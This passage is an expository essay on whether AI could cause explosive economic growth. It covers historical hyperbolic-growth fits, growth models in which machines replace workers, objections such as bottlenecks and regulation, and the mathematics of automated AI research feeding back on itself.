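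Roodman takes the result that output becomes infinite in 2047 as a sign of instability, not as a literal forecast. Standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that some inputs, usually labour and technology, grow at a fixed rate whatever happens to the economy. He found that if every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy either takes off or decays. When he added natural resources that production uses up, output in the model shot upwards and then fell to zero. He thinks a boom or a collapse is more likely than forecasters assume, and that AI is the most plausible cause of a boom.

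Roodman also questions the most common explanation for steady growth, population growth. The US population growth rate fell by three quarters between the 1820s and the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. But instability in this sense doesn't tell us whether growth will speed up or slow down, or when, so it is a reason to widen the range of a forecast more than to raise the forecast.

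### How reliable the ancient figures are

All these results depend on later estimates, because nobody recorded the numbers at the time. Kremer and Roodman both used a population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

The oldest figures are the least reliable. Hanson replaced one set of prehistoric population estimates because they were forty-year-old speculation, and used a newer estimate of half a million people for around 750,000 BCE. Roodman multiplied the population density behind that newer estimate by the inhabited area and got 9.65 million. He wrote to Kenneth Weiss, the scientist who had made the estimate, and Weiss readily assumed that his own paper contained a mistake.

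Estimates of early incomes are no more reliable. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world income per person fell slightly between the years 1 and 1000, then rose by a quarter by 1500. Hanson's data relied on an earlier method that placed most of the rise in the first thousand years. For dates before 1500 that Maddison did not cover, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling after the Black Death, when historians think survivors in Europe became better off.

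Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined this evidence, including archaeological data that he believed economists had not used before. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that it had been rising steadily before then. A single jump fits the data at least as well as a steady rise.

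An error in a single population estimate could account for the earlier acceleration. On Roodman's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.064% a year from then until 1500. If 252 million people were alive in the year 1 instead of 168 million, the two rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and growth slows slightly. An error of that size is quite possible, since one widely used database gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for that date.

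The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this in a reply to Garfinkel, but drew a different conclusion. He argued that setting aside the doubtful centuries removes some evidence for steady acceleration but also some evidence against it, since growth between 1 and 1500 was slower than a hyperbola implies. The better data since 1500 show growth rising over several centuries, which fits a hyperbola better than a few separate exponentials. He also thought a model with several jumps should have to fit much better to be preferred, because it has more numbers to adjust.

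Other evidence is mixed. Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* reports that the growth of economic efficiency in England rose from near zero to almost 1% a year within about fifty years of 1800, which looks like a jump. Yakovenko refitted the population data and found a break around 1700, after which the curve heads towards infinity about four times as steeply. But AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) puts the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend, though the group calls its analysis very crude. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who has used the accelerating pattern in his own arguments, calls the fit reasonable though ambiguous.

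Garfinkel's critique has little effect on the 2047 date. When Roodman raised or lowered all the early figures in line with their uncertainty, the median moved only to 2043 or 2050, because the date depends mostly on the current size of the economy. The critique is a stronger objection to the claim that acceleration is the normal course of history. If growth jumped once, for reasons particular to the eighteenth century, another acceleration would need a new cause. It could still happen, since the Industrial Revolution came after thousands of years of slow growth, but the long record would no longer be a reason to expect it.

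### Why growth stopped accelerating

The evidence against the date comes from recent figures, which are the most reliable. World output rose almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019. With B at 0.55, this should have more than tripled the growth rate. Instead growth slowed from 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3.5% in the 2010s, which clearly contradicts the curve. The comment *Hyperbolic growth* calls such a long slowdown apparently unprecedented and suggests that the fastest growth may already be behind us. The older data are too unreliable to confirm that the slowdown is unprecedented.

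The slowdown also undermines the forecast's starting point. Roodman's model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy, without using the recent growth rate. At the 2019 level of output, his estimates imply underlying growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth was 2.9%. Without the random shocks, a hyperbola with B at 0.55 that starts from 7% growth reaches infinity in about 25 years, close to his median. Starting from 2.9%, it takes more than 60 years, which moves the date to around 2080. This later date still assumes that growth starts rising again immediately.

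Predicted singularity dates have tended to move later as new data arrive. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median date was 2031. Extending the series to 2019 moved it to 2047.

| Curve | Data | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population to 1958 | 2026 |
| Hanson's comparison hyperbola | World output to 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman, with an older set of income estimates | World output to 2000 | 2022 |
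| Roodman | World output to 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, preferred version | World output to 2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman, using every year since 1950 | World output to 2019 | 2073 |
| Roodman | Population to 2019 | 2175 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

Three of these dates have already passed. Yakovenko modifies the curve so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. The population was already 8.06 billion in 2023, so growth would have to almost stop within a few years.

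The demographic transition explains why the curves failed. In Kremer's mechanism, higher output has to lead to more people. For most of history it did, and nearly all the growth in world output was growth in population. Since the 1960s, output per person has risen strongly while birth rates have fallen, so higher output has not brought the extra people, and the extra ideas, that the mechanism requires. One common explanation, which Roodman cites, is that as technology made skills more valuable, parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on educating each one.

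Roodman's results also suggest that population growth accounts for much of the long, fairly smooth acceleration in total output. When he fitted the same model to output per person alone, it performed badly, and the typical simulated history reached infinity before 6600 BCE. Until about 1800, total output mostly reflected the number of people living near subsistence.

Richer societies spend more on research, so output may also feed back into ideas directly. In Roodman's theoretical model, this can be enough for explosive growth even when ideas are getting harder to find. The period since 1960 is a fairly direct test. Output and research both expanded enormously, yet growth did not accelerate, so research spending by a human population with falling birth rates has not been enough to replace the old loop between population and output.

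The 2047 date fails as a forecast because it assumes that extra output still leads to extra people, and so to more ideas, as strongly as it once did. That feedback weakened two generations ago. Growth might accelerate again if extra output once more produced extra minds to have ideas, including artificial ones. The historical data can't be used to predict when that would begin, because they contain no information about how soon anyone will build artificial minds or how many tasks those could take over.

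## What growth models predict when machines can replace workers

If machines could do everything that workers do, people could enlarge the workforce by investing in machines, much as they now invest in trucks or office buildings. Economists can work out the consequences by changing one assumption in their standard growth models. Growth in the models usually becomes much faster, but how much faster depends on what the machines cost, which tasks they leave to people and how hard new ideas are to find.

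### Why investment alone runs out

The usual starting point is a formula for output,

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is capital's share of income, about a third. If K and L both double, so does output, because a second set of factories and workers can make as much as the first. If only K doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26%, since the same workers have to run twice as many machines.

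Each year people invest a fraction s of output Y, and a fraction d of capital K wears out, so capital grows at the rate s·Y/K − d. Suppose s is 20%, d is 5% and each dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year, roughly the American figure. Capital then grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. But output grows more slowly than capital, so the yield falls. When it reaches 25 cents, investment only replaces what wears out, and growth stops. By then capital has doubled and output has risen by 26%. Further growth needs more workers or better technology.

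### When investment can add workers

Suppose firms can buy a machine able to do any worker's job. Once these machines greatly outnumber people, doubling the capital stock doubles both the equipment and the workforce, so output doubles. The formula for output becomes Y = B·K, where K is the capital stock and B is a constant output per dollar of capital. The economy then grows at s·B − d, where s is the share of output invested and d is the depreciation rate, for as long as people keep investing, even if nobody has a new idea.

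But full automation does not guarantee fast growth. With a yield of 40 cents, this economy would grow by 3% a year forever. The yield depends on the price of the machines. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. The table combines these figures with the saving and depreciation rates above.

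| Price of a machine that does one worker's job | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth without new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| $850,000 | $0.13 | none |
| $200,000 | $0.35 | 2% |
| $100,000 | $0.55 | 6% |
| $50,000 | $0.88 | 13% |
| $18,000 | $1.74 | 30% |

The top row shows the break-even price. In a model that Trammell and Korinek describe, firms start building such machines once capital per worker exceeds half the machine's price (with α at a third). As an economy gets richer, capital per worker rises and so does the break-even price, so firms would eventually adopt the machines even if they never got cheaper. But explosive growth requires a price far below the break-even price.

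Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that chips able to match the processing of a human brain cost about $15,000. In their model, with a saving rate of 20%, growth can reach 30% only if such a machine costs no more than roughly that amount. Their estimate assumes that software is as efficient as the brain and that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which is their best guess. If the brain performs 10^16, the machine would cost $150,000, and they think explosive growth would then be unlikely at 2023 prices, though the price of computing had been halving about every two and a half years.

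Their figure also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. An industrial robot for spot welding costs on the order of $100,000, which alone would move the economy from the bottom row of the table to the third. Robots can work around the clock, which would offset part of this cost. Erdil and Besiroglu also treat depreciation as negligible in their growth formula, although they spread the cost of a chip over three years. If all capital lost 30% of its value each year, growth in the bottom row would fall to 5%. They reply that a saving rate of 40% would restore explosive growth, and that some East Asian countries have saved that much. I think the calculation shows that machines alone could produce 30% growth if they were cheap and durable enough, and that this is harder to achieve for physical work.

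Better technology raises the yield over time. If the yield starts at one dollar, which alone gives growth of 15%, and technology improves by 1% a year, growth starts at 16%, passes 30% after 53 years and keeps rising. This is the simplest example of what Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call a Type I explosion, in which output never becomes infinite.

### When machines also produce ideas

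The models so far assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. But machines that can do any job can also do research, so a larger economy would have more researchers as well as more workers. Doubling the machines would double output with existing designs, and the extra research would raise it further because every factory can use the same new ideas. Doubling the inputs would therefore more than double output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

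Ideas also get harder to find, which works in the other direction. With one addition, the earlier formula for the growth of knowledge becomes

g = k·R^λ / A^β,

where R is research effort and the diminishing-returns parameter β works as before. The new exponent λ, usually below 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If R doubles, A can rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β) before the growth rate of knowledge falls back to where it was. Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/β to be 0.32, from an estimate for the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. On that figure, twice the research effort supports about 25% more knowledge, and twice as many machines produce about 2.5 times the output.

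In general, growth accelerates towards a mathematical singularity if

α + λ/β > 1,

where α is now the exponent on everything that investment can enlarge, including artificial workers. With λ/β at 0.32, that exponent has to exceed 0.68. Full automation would bring it close to 1, so the condition holds with room to spare even though ideas are getting harder to find.

Aghion and colleagues show that partial automation can be enough to make growth accelerate. They interpret the exponents on capital in production and research as the fractions of tasks that machines do in each. When β is 3, there is no duplication, and the two fractions are equal, the threshold is three quarters (0.75 + 0.75/3 = 1). If machines do about a third of the tasks in each, the sum is only 0.44, which is consistent with growth not having accelerated so far. Trammell found an error in the published proof and supplied a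 correct one, so the condition still holds.

### Imperfect substitutes

The three-quarters threshold depends on how well machines can make up for a shortage of people. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this, and the formula used so far assumes it is 1. The table shows what happens at other values if labour stays at 1, capital grows and both start out equally important.

| Capital | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
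|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

With σ at 0.5, unlimited capital can at most double output, because the tasks that need people limit production. With σ at 2, output eventually becomes nearly proportional to capital, as it would if machines could replace people entirely. Aghion and colleagues therefore find that when σ is below 1, growth can explode only if machines take over every task.

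Nordhaus built his model of the singularity around this parameter. He divides inputs into information capital, whose productivity improves rapidly, and everything else. If the two substitute easily (σ above 1), firms shift towards information capital, its share of costs rises towards 100% and growth accelerates. If they substitute poorly, its share shrinks and even very rapid progress in computing eventually adds almost nothing to growth. In a simulation with σ at 1.25, a fixed workforce and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth looks ordinary for decades and becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, even though workers' share of income falls towards zero.

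Nordhaus applies the same reasoning to what people buy. If people spend a larger share of their income on information as it gets cheaper, total growth moves towards the growth rate of the information sector. If σ is 1.25 and that sector starts at 2% of spending and improves by 10% a year while the rest of the economy does not improve, information would take about 155 years to reach half of spending. Total growth would then be 5% a year, and it could never exceed 10%.

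Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) are below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. These estimates are good evidence that today's machines cannot drive growth on their own, but much weaker evidence about machines that could do most jobs. They describe equipment that needs operators, and a machine that needed none would have a different elasticity.

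### Automating production but not research, or research but not production

Trammell and Korinek consider each kind of automation separately. They find that automating production alone would raise growth sharply, because machines could then build more machines, and ordinary technical progress would speed this up.

Automating research alone might not overturn forecasts of steady growth. The number of workers would still limit production, so output would be roughly proportional to A·L, and the capital available for research would grow only as fast as output. With a constant population, the extra research would sustain growth only if λ were at least as large as β, which it would not be if λ/β were about a third. At that ratio, if the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run growth in output per person only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

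The temporary effect could still be large. Suppose β is 3, knowledge is growing by 2% a year, and research effort suddenly rises tenfold and stays there. Growth in knowledge jumps to 20%, then falls to 2.9% after ten years as the easier discoveries run out. Over that decade knowledge nearly doubles. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as capable and efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. They also estimate that this capacity has been doubling every ten months. Such a surge might also be enough to develop machines that automate production, after which growth would no longer depend on the number of people.

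Other models are less favourable to explosive growth. Some experiments may have to wait for earlier ones to finish, so extra researchers eventually add nothing. Automation can also weaken the incentive to do research. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, machines speed up the first stage of innovation, but people still have to complete the second. New products then replace old ones so quickly that firms earn little from human research, and growth can fall. However, software and chip research may have much higher returns than research in general, in which case automating research could be enough to produce explosive growth.

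### The knife-edge objection

Samuel Hammond makes the main theoretical objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). In the formula Y = B·K, the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If it were slightly lower, returns would diminish and growth would eventually fade, while a slightly higher exponent would make output infinite. Hammond calls explosive growth "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics" because it follows from the economist's assumption that machines can make more machines without limit.

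He is right about the distant future, but an exponent slightly below one hardly changes a forecast. Suppose the exponent is 0.95 and capital at first grows by 30% a year. After capital has increased a thousandfold, it is still growing by about 20% a year. With the saving and depreciation rates used above, growth would stop only after capital had risen by a factor of almost 10^17. With the present exponent of a third, growth without new ideas stops once capital has doubled. Adding ideas makes the result depend even less on the exact exponent, since any exponent above 0.68 then makes growth accelerate.

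Steady growth itself requires special assumptions. In the model with ideas and a constant population, growth speeds up if α + λ/β is above 1, fades if it is below 1, and stays constant only if it is exactly 1. Davidson found that most theories of lasting exponential growth need a similar coincidence, and he cites a proof that covers a wide class of them. The theory he finds most convincing doesn't need these parameters to take exact values, but it does need the population to keep growing exponentially, which UN projections contradict. Anyone who rejects explosive growth because it needs special assumptions therefore has the same reason to doubt permanent 2% growth.

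Davidson discusses a possible exception, a model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which new firms keep entering and spread research spending more thinly, at just the pace that holds growth steady. Hammond illustrates a similar mechanism with a pizzeria that gets more productive the more it sells. Eventually its customers tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, for which ideas about pizza are of limited use. Davidson gives Peretto's model some weight but finds two of its implications hard to believe: firms would have to multiply faster than people, and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity.

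Hammond's stronger arguments do not depend on knife-edge conditions. He expects the return to research to fall towards zero rather than stay at 0.32. He also argues that GDP counts only what people value enough to buy, and a person with a thousand cars still has only 24 hours in a day. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would raise GDP by orders of magnitude without any new technology. Their reply leaves room for decades of explosive growth, but it becomes less persuasive as people approach that standard. Hammond does expect AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, for a limited time.

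### Land and energy

Natural resources could still limit growth when machines can replace workers, because their supply is limited. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at under 5%, which suggests that they are not yet a tight constraint. If land is a fixed input with a 5% share and everything else can accumulate, the long-run growth rate is the growth rate of technology divided by 0.05. Technology that improves by 1% a year would then support growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when labour is the fixed input and has a two-thirds share. A fixed input with a small share therefore slows growth but still leaves it far above normal.

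The resource share would rise if people could not find substitutes for land and energy. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore ask how far the economy could expand without any gain in efficiency. Cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for a 67-fold expansion. People use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures range from about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth. At 30% growth a year, the economy would use up the land in 16 years and the sunlight in 32. Explosive growth would therefore be possible within these limits, but it would end within a generation unless efficiency improved.

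Builders might be unable to add power stations, mines and factories fast enough for explosive growth. China sustained growth of around 10% a year and occasionally reached 15%, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that 30% is only twice that peak. Hammond objects that China was catching up from a low base. I think he is right to discount the precedent, since China could copy factories and power grids that already worked elsewhere, while an economy growing explosively at the frontier would have to design them as it went. Erdil and Besiroglu start with a rough 40% chance that a bottleneck of this kind appears before growth has risen tenfold, then lower it after examining particular inputs.

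### Regulation

Governments could slow the process by restricting the largest training runs, which need too much hardware to hide easily, by barring AI from working unsupervised in courts and hospitals, or by using copyright law to limit training data. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold worldwide for decades, because the economic and military rewards for breaking them would be enormous and the rules would get harder to enforce as training costs fell. In *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with the economist Clancy, Besiroglu estimates that the cost of training a given system falls by about 60% a year, which would reduce it to about a ten-thousandth in a decade.

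Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is Britain's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers evaded it from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s. The example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about rules on use at home, which governments enforce more easily. Clancy lists some that already exist: clinical trials for drugs, planning permission, clearance for autonomous aircraft and licences for doctors, lawyers and plumbers. Such rules could hold back growth without stopping AI research if they kept people in enough essential jobs.

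Davidson replies that a single permissive country would be enough. If that country started with 5% of world output and grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 2%, world growth would pass 30% in about nine years. This assumes the country could sustain that growth on its own, but it would need chips, energy and materials from elsewhere, and its rivals could refuse to sell them.

### The pace of automation

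A huge increase in output does not count as explosive growth if it takes long enough. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, output rises 10,000-fold, spread evenly over 80 years. That is 12% growth a year, far above any official forecast but well short of 30%. To average 30%, the increase would have to happen within 35 years. They think full automation could take at most 30 to 40 years from the point where AI noticeably affects the economy. If the 10,000-fold increase took that long, growth would average close to 30%.

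They add that most of the gain would come late. Suppose machines do all but a fraction f of tasks at negligible cost, and the displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

With σ at 0.5 and a tenth of tasks left to people, output is 100 times its original level. If machines take over one percentage point of the original tasks each year, automating the first half takes 50 years and raises output fourfold, or under 3% a year. Going from 10% of tasks left to 5% also raises output fourfold, but in five years, or 32% a year. The formula overstates the gains when machines are scarce. If today's chips amount to ten million brain-equivalents, they would add well under 1% to a world workforce of more than three billion, but if that total doubled every ten months, it would match the workforce in about seven years.

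The result also depends on the pace of automation. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, instead of 1% of the original list, the same formula gives steady growth of 2% forever. Clancy uses a version of this model, adapted from Aghion and colleagues, to explain why growth hardly changed in the twentieth century even as machines took over one job after another. He says growth would explode only if AI automated tasks much faster than before or automated all of them.

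Besiroglu expects both. Earlier inventions each automated a small part of production, and engineers had to redesign the surrounding work every time. With AI, firms can improve performance on many tasks at once by buying more computing power. He thinks there will be enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks at most a few decades after there is enough for the first 20%. As the remaining human tasks become more expensive, investors will also have more reason to automate them.

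Clancy thinks "a billion little bottlenecks" will slow AI-driven growth. Some jobs need robots, and others need data that accumulates only as fast as an apprentice learns. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. Audiences want human performers, and voters may insist on human judges. Much intelligence also goes into contests that yield no overall gain, such as advertising wars and patent fights. Where AI makes rapid progress, the products may become so cheap that they hardly count in GDP.

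Besiroglu answers that a thousand times more thinking would change how people do experiments. An engineering team could test many rockets in parallel, and better simulations could replace some tests. He argues that a resource will hold growth back only if it is vital, has no substitute and cannot be expanded even tenfold. These replies are reasonable for any single bottleneck but weaker against Clancy's claim that many small delays will combine. Clancy also points out that they mostly assume the AI is already as powerful as Besiroglu expects.

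### How likely explosive growth would be

Erdil and Besiroglu judge nine objections separately, on the assumption that AI can do most or all of the work people do.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | unlikely |
| Automation spreads slowly | unlikely |
| AI systems are too unreliable or unsafe to deploy widely | unlikely |
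| Official statistics miss the growth | unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not accelerate growth | very unlikely |
| Physical laws limit output | very unlikely |

Obstacles that are each unlikely to prevent explosive growth can together be likely to prevent it. If the first five each had a 15% chance of doing so and were independent, the chance of avoiding all five would be 44%. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the obstacles are not independent, because very capable AI would help overcome most of them, while several would arise at once if AI proved disappointing. They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not, given AI that can replace workers, and think any probability below 20% is unreasonably low.

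In the debate, Besiroglu gives a 65% chance that growth will run at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, while Clancy gives 10% to 20%. They agree on most of the theory, and Clancy expects advanced AI to raise growth. But he distrusts the models outside the conditions economists built them to explain, because a simplification that is harmless at 2% growth might matter a lot at 20%. I think this is the best reason for caution. The models strongly support the claim that machines able to replace people would raise growth well above 2%, since that result holds when many of the assumptions are changed. They give much weaker support for 30% growth, which depends on prices, delays and elasticities that nobody has observed in such an economy.

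In 2021, Davidson estimated a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to cause explosive growth this century, and a chance of over a third that it would then do so. Together, these give a chance of explosive growth of over 10%. AI has advanced a great deal since then. By September 2025, Trammell and Korinek could cite a median forecast of 2033, from the prediction site Metaculus, for AI that matches people at any intellectual task. The 30% therefore looks too low now. The one-third is harder to update, because better AI does not by itself show how quickly the rest of the economy could respond.

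## When AI research could feed on itself

Good expected machines that design machines to set off an explosion, because each design would be better than the last. Better designs are not enough on their own. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given set of chips. If a fixed team of researchers improves it, then in suitable units

dS/dt = S^(1−β),

where β is the diminishing-returns parameter for software. Dividing by S gives a growth rate of S^(−β), which falls as S rises whenever β is above zero. With β at 1, S grows by the same amount every year. If the first doubling takes one year, the next takes two and the one after that takes four.

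Progress speeds up only if research effort rises along with S. AI makes that possible, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. If they do all the research, effort is proportional to S, and the equation becomes

dS/dt = S × S^(1−β) = S^(2−β).

The growth rate is now S^(1−β). It rises towards a mathematical singularity if β is below 1, falls if β is above 1 and stays constant if β is exactly 1. Suppose instead that AI does a fraction f of the research tasks and people do the rest. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, doubling the number of artificial researchers multiplies research effort by 2^f, and software growth accelerates only if f/β is above 1.

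Even if a growth equation has a singularity, it may be a long way off, as the roboticist Hans Moravec showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). If x grows at the rate x^(1+1/n), it reaches infinity at time n, however large n is. If software starts out growing at 100% a year, the singularity comes after one year with an exponent of 2, ten years with 1.1, and a century with 1.01.

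### Software, chips and money

Trammell and Korinek concluded that automating research might not produce explosive growth by itself. That conclusion rests on a β of about 3, an estimate for research across the whole US economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Korinek co-wrote, models software and chips separately because ideas in those fields seem to get harder to find much more slowly than in the economy as a whole.

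The model's central quantity is the amount of AI labour, which depends on the number of chips, the performance of each chip and the efficiency of the software. AI labour can increase itself in two ways. It can do research that improves software and chips, which is the technological loop. It can also raise output, part of which pays for more chips, which is the economic loop. Growth becomes explosive, in the sense that its rate keeps rising, if

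f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1.

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in chip (hardware) research and f_A in all other research. The three βs are the diminishing-returns parameters for those kinds of research, and α is capital's share of income, about a third.

The sum works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. This eventually raises output directly by f_Y per cent, and spending on chips rises with it. The extra research makes software f_S/β_S per cent better and chips f_H/β_H per cent better. Research elsewhere improves general technology by f_A/β_A per cent. Dividing this last term by 1−α accounts for the extra factories and equipment that a richer economy builds. The four terms add up to the further percentage increase in AI labour caused by the first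 1%. If they add up to 0.5, the successive rounds are 1%, ½%, ¼% and so on, for a total of 2%. If they add up to more than 1, each round is larger than the one before.

The next table uses the values of Davidson and colleagues, which come from comparing past research effort with past progress.

| Tasks that AI takes over | β | Contribution to the sum if AI does all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | – | 1 |
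| Software research | about 1 | about 1 |
| Chip research | 0.2 | 5 |
| All other research | 3.1 | 0.5 |

Chip research dominates. Automating a given share of it counts five times as much as automating the same share of ordinary production, and about ten times as much as automating the same share of research outside computing. (*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same four economists, gives the ratio to ordinary production as about ten, which the condition does not reproduce with these values.)

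### How little automation the condition requires

If AI does the same share f of the tasks in every sector, the sum is about 7.5f, and it passes 1 when f reaches 13%.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Share of tasks at which growth becomes explosive |
|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 13% |
| Software and chip research only | 17% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Everywhere except chip research | 40% |
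| Software research only | 100%, and then only at the borderline |

Growth also rises steeply before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate. In a simplified version of their model, growth is 1.5 times its original rate with 5% of tasks automated, 2.3 times with 8%, 3.6 times with 10% and almost nine times with 12%. Forecasts of steady growth could therefore be badly wrong even if automation stopped short of the threshold.

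In the second and third rows of the table, AI does none of the work of producing goods, so AI labour explodes while output grows as before. Even if AI did 5% of production tasks, AI labour that doubled every year would add only about 3.5 percentage points a year to output growth through production. To add 30 points this way, AI labour would have to grow about 400-fold a year. The chip industry could therefore be well into an explosion before much of it was visible in output statistics.

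The software result is also fragile. With β_S at exactly 1, fully automated software research gives exponential progress at a rate proportional to the number of chips. If software were tripling in efficiency every year, quadrupling the number of chips would make it improve 81-fold a year. According to the column, the world's stock of computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, a fourfold increase every 14 months. Software progress could thus accelerate for as long as people kept buying chips at that pace, even though the software loop alone would not cause it to accelerate.

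*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, published by Davidson's employer, the research group Forethought, gives rougher estimates. It puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, once AI has automated research, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The 65% estimate is much more cautious than the model's result, a sum of 5 for fully automated chip research. The small β_H is based on decades when chips improved enormously, but physical limits could end that trend before AI could extend it much.

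### A singularity within six years

In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues start from recent trends in AI progress and assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. The model reaches a singularity within six years. Under these assumptions, the sum in the condition is about 1.32, with 1 from software research, 0.25 from chip research and 0.07 from everything else. Without the automated chip research, it would be 1.07, which is still above the threshold, but the singularity could then be much further off. The economists warn that an economy close to the threshold may take many decades to reach a singularity.

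They describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope and their conclusion as "a statement about possibility". Its most important simplification is to assume an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks that only people can do become bottlenecks, so AI labour matters less to output as it becomes more plentiful, and the acceleration fades.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. How fast is that? In a standard model with elasticity σ, AI labour keeps the same influence on output only if the ratio of automated tasks to human tasks rises in proportion to

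(AI labour per human worker)^(1−σ).

With σ at 0.5, the ratio of automated to non-automated tasks has to double each time AI labour per worker quadruples. Suppose AI does 13% of tasks at the start and AI labour doubles every year. After ten years, AI would have to do 83% of tasks. If AI labour grew faster than that, as it would in an explosion, automation would have to speed up too. So automation must keep expanding after it reaches the 13% threshold, and it would fall behind if engineers got stuck on some essential group of tasks for a few years.

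### Improvements come in rounds

All these equations also assume that an improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory first has to train the next model, which can take months, and a chip company has to design and manufacture the next chip. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

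Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, worked out an early example in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years and that the pace of this progress is proportional to the size of the research community. Once artificial scientists double that community, costs halve every two years, which makes further artificial scientists cheaper. If a year's spending could buy as many artificial scientists as there are human ones at the initial prices, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21½. Solomonoff thought such infinities usually mean that the equations have broken down, but he still considered a hundredfold expansion within the 11 years very likely.

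Ord retells the idea in a simpler form. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They themselves now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every doubling took two years, only two would fit, and a finite number of finite improvements, however large, cannot add up to infinity.

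The table compares the two cases. In the second, each round squares the speed of the computers instead of doubling it.

| Rounds completed | Shrinking rounds: year | Speed | Two-year rounds: year | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 16 | 6 | 256 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 32 | 8 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 64 | 10 | 4.3 billion |

The economy with two-year rounds makes far more progress in each round and grows much faster than exponentially, but it never reaches a singularity. The other economy reaches one in year 4.

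Shrinking rounds produce a singularity only if they shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. If computers of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, the rounds last 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which adds up to about 1.64 times the length of the first round. If they are only n times as fast, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the total grows without limit. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec found a similar contrast. Progress stays exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but reaches a singularity if it rises with the square of knowledge. He assumed that knowledge both improves each computer and increases the number of computers.

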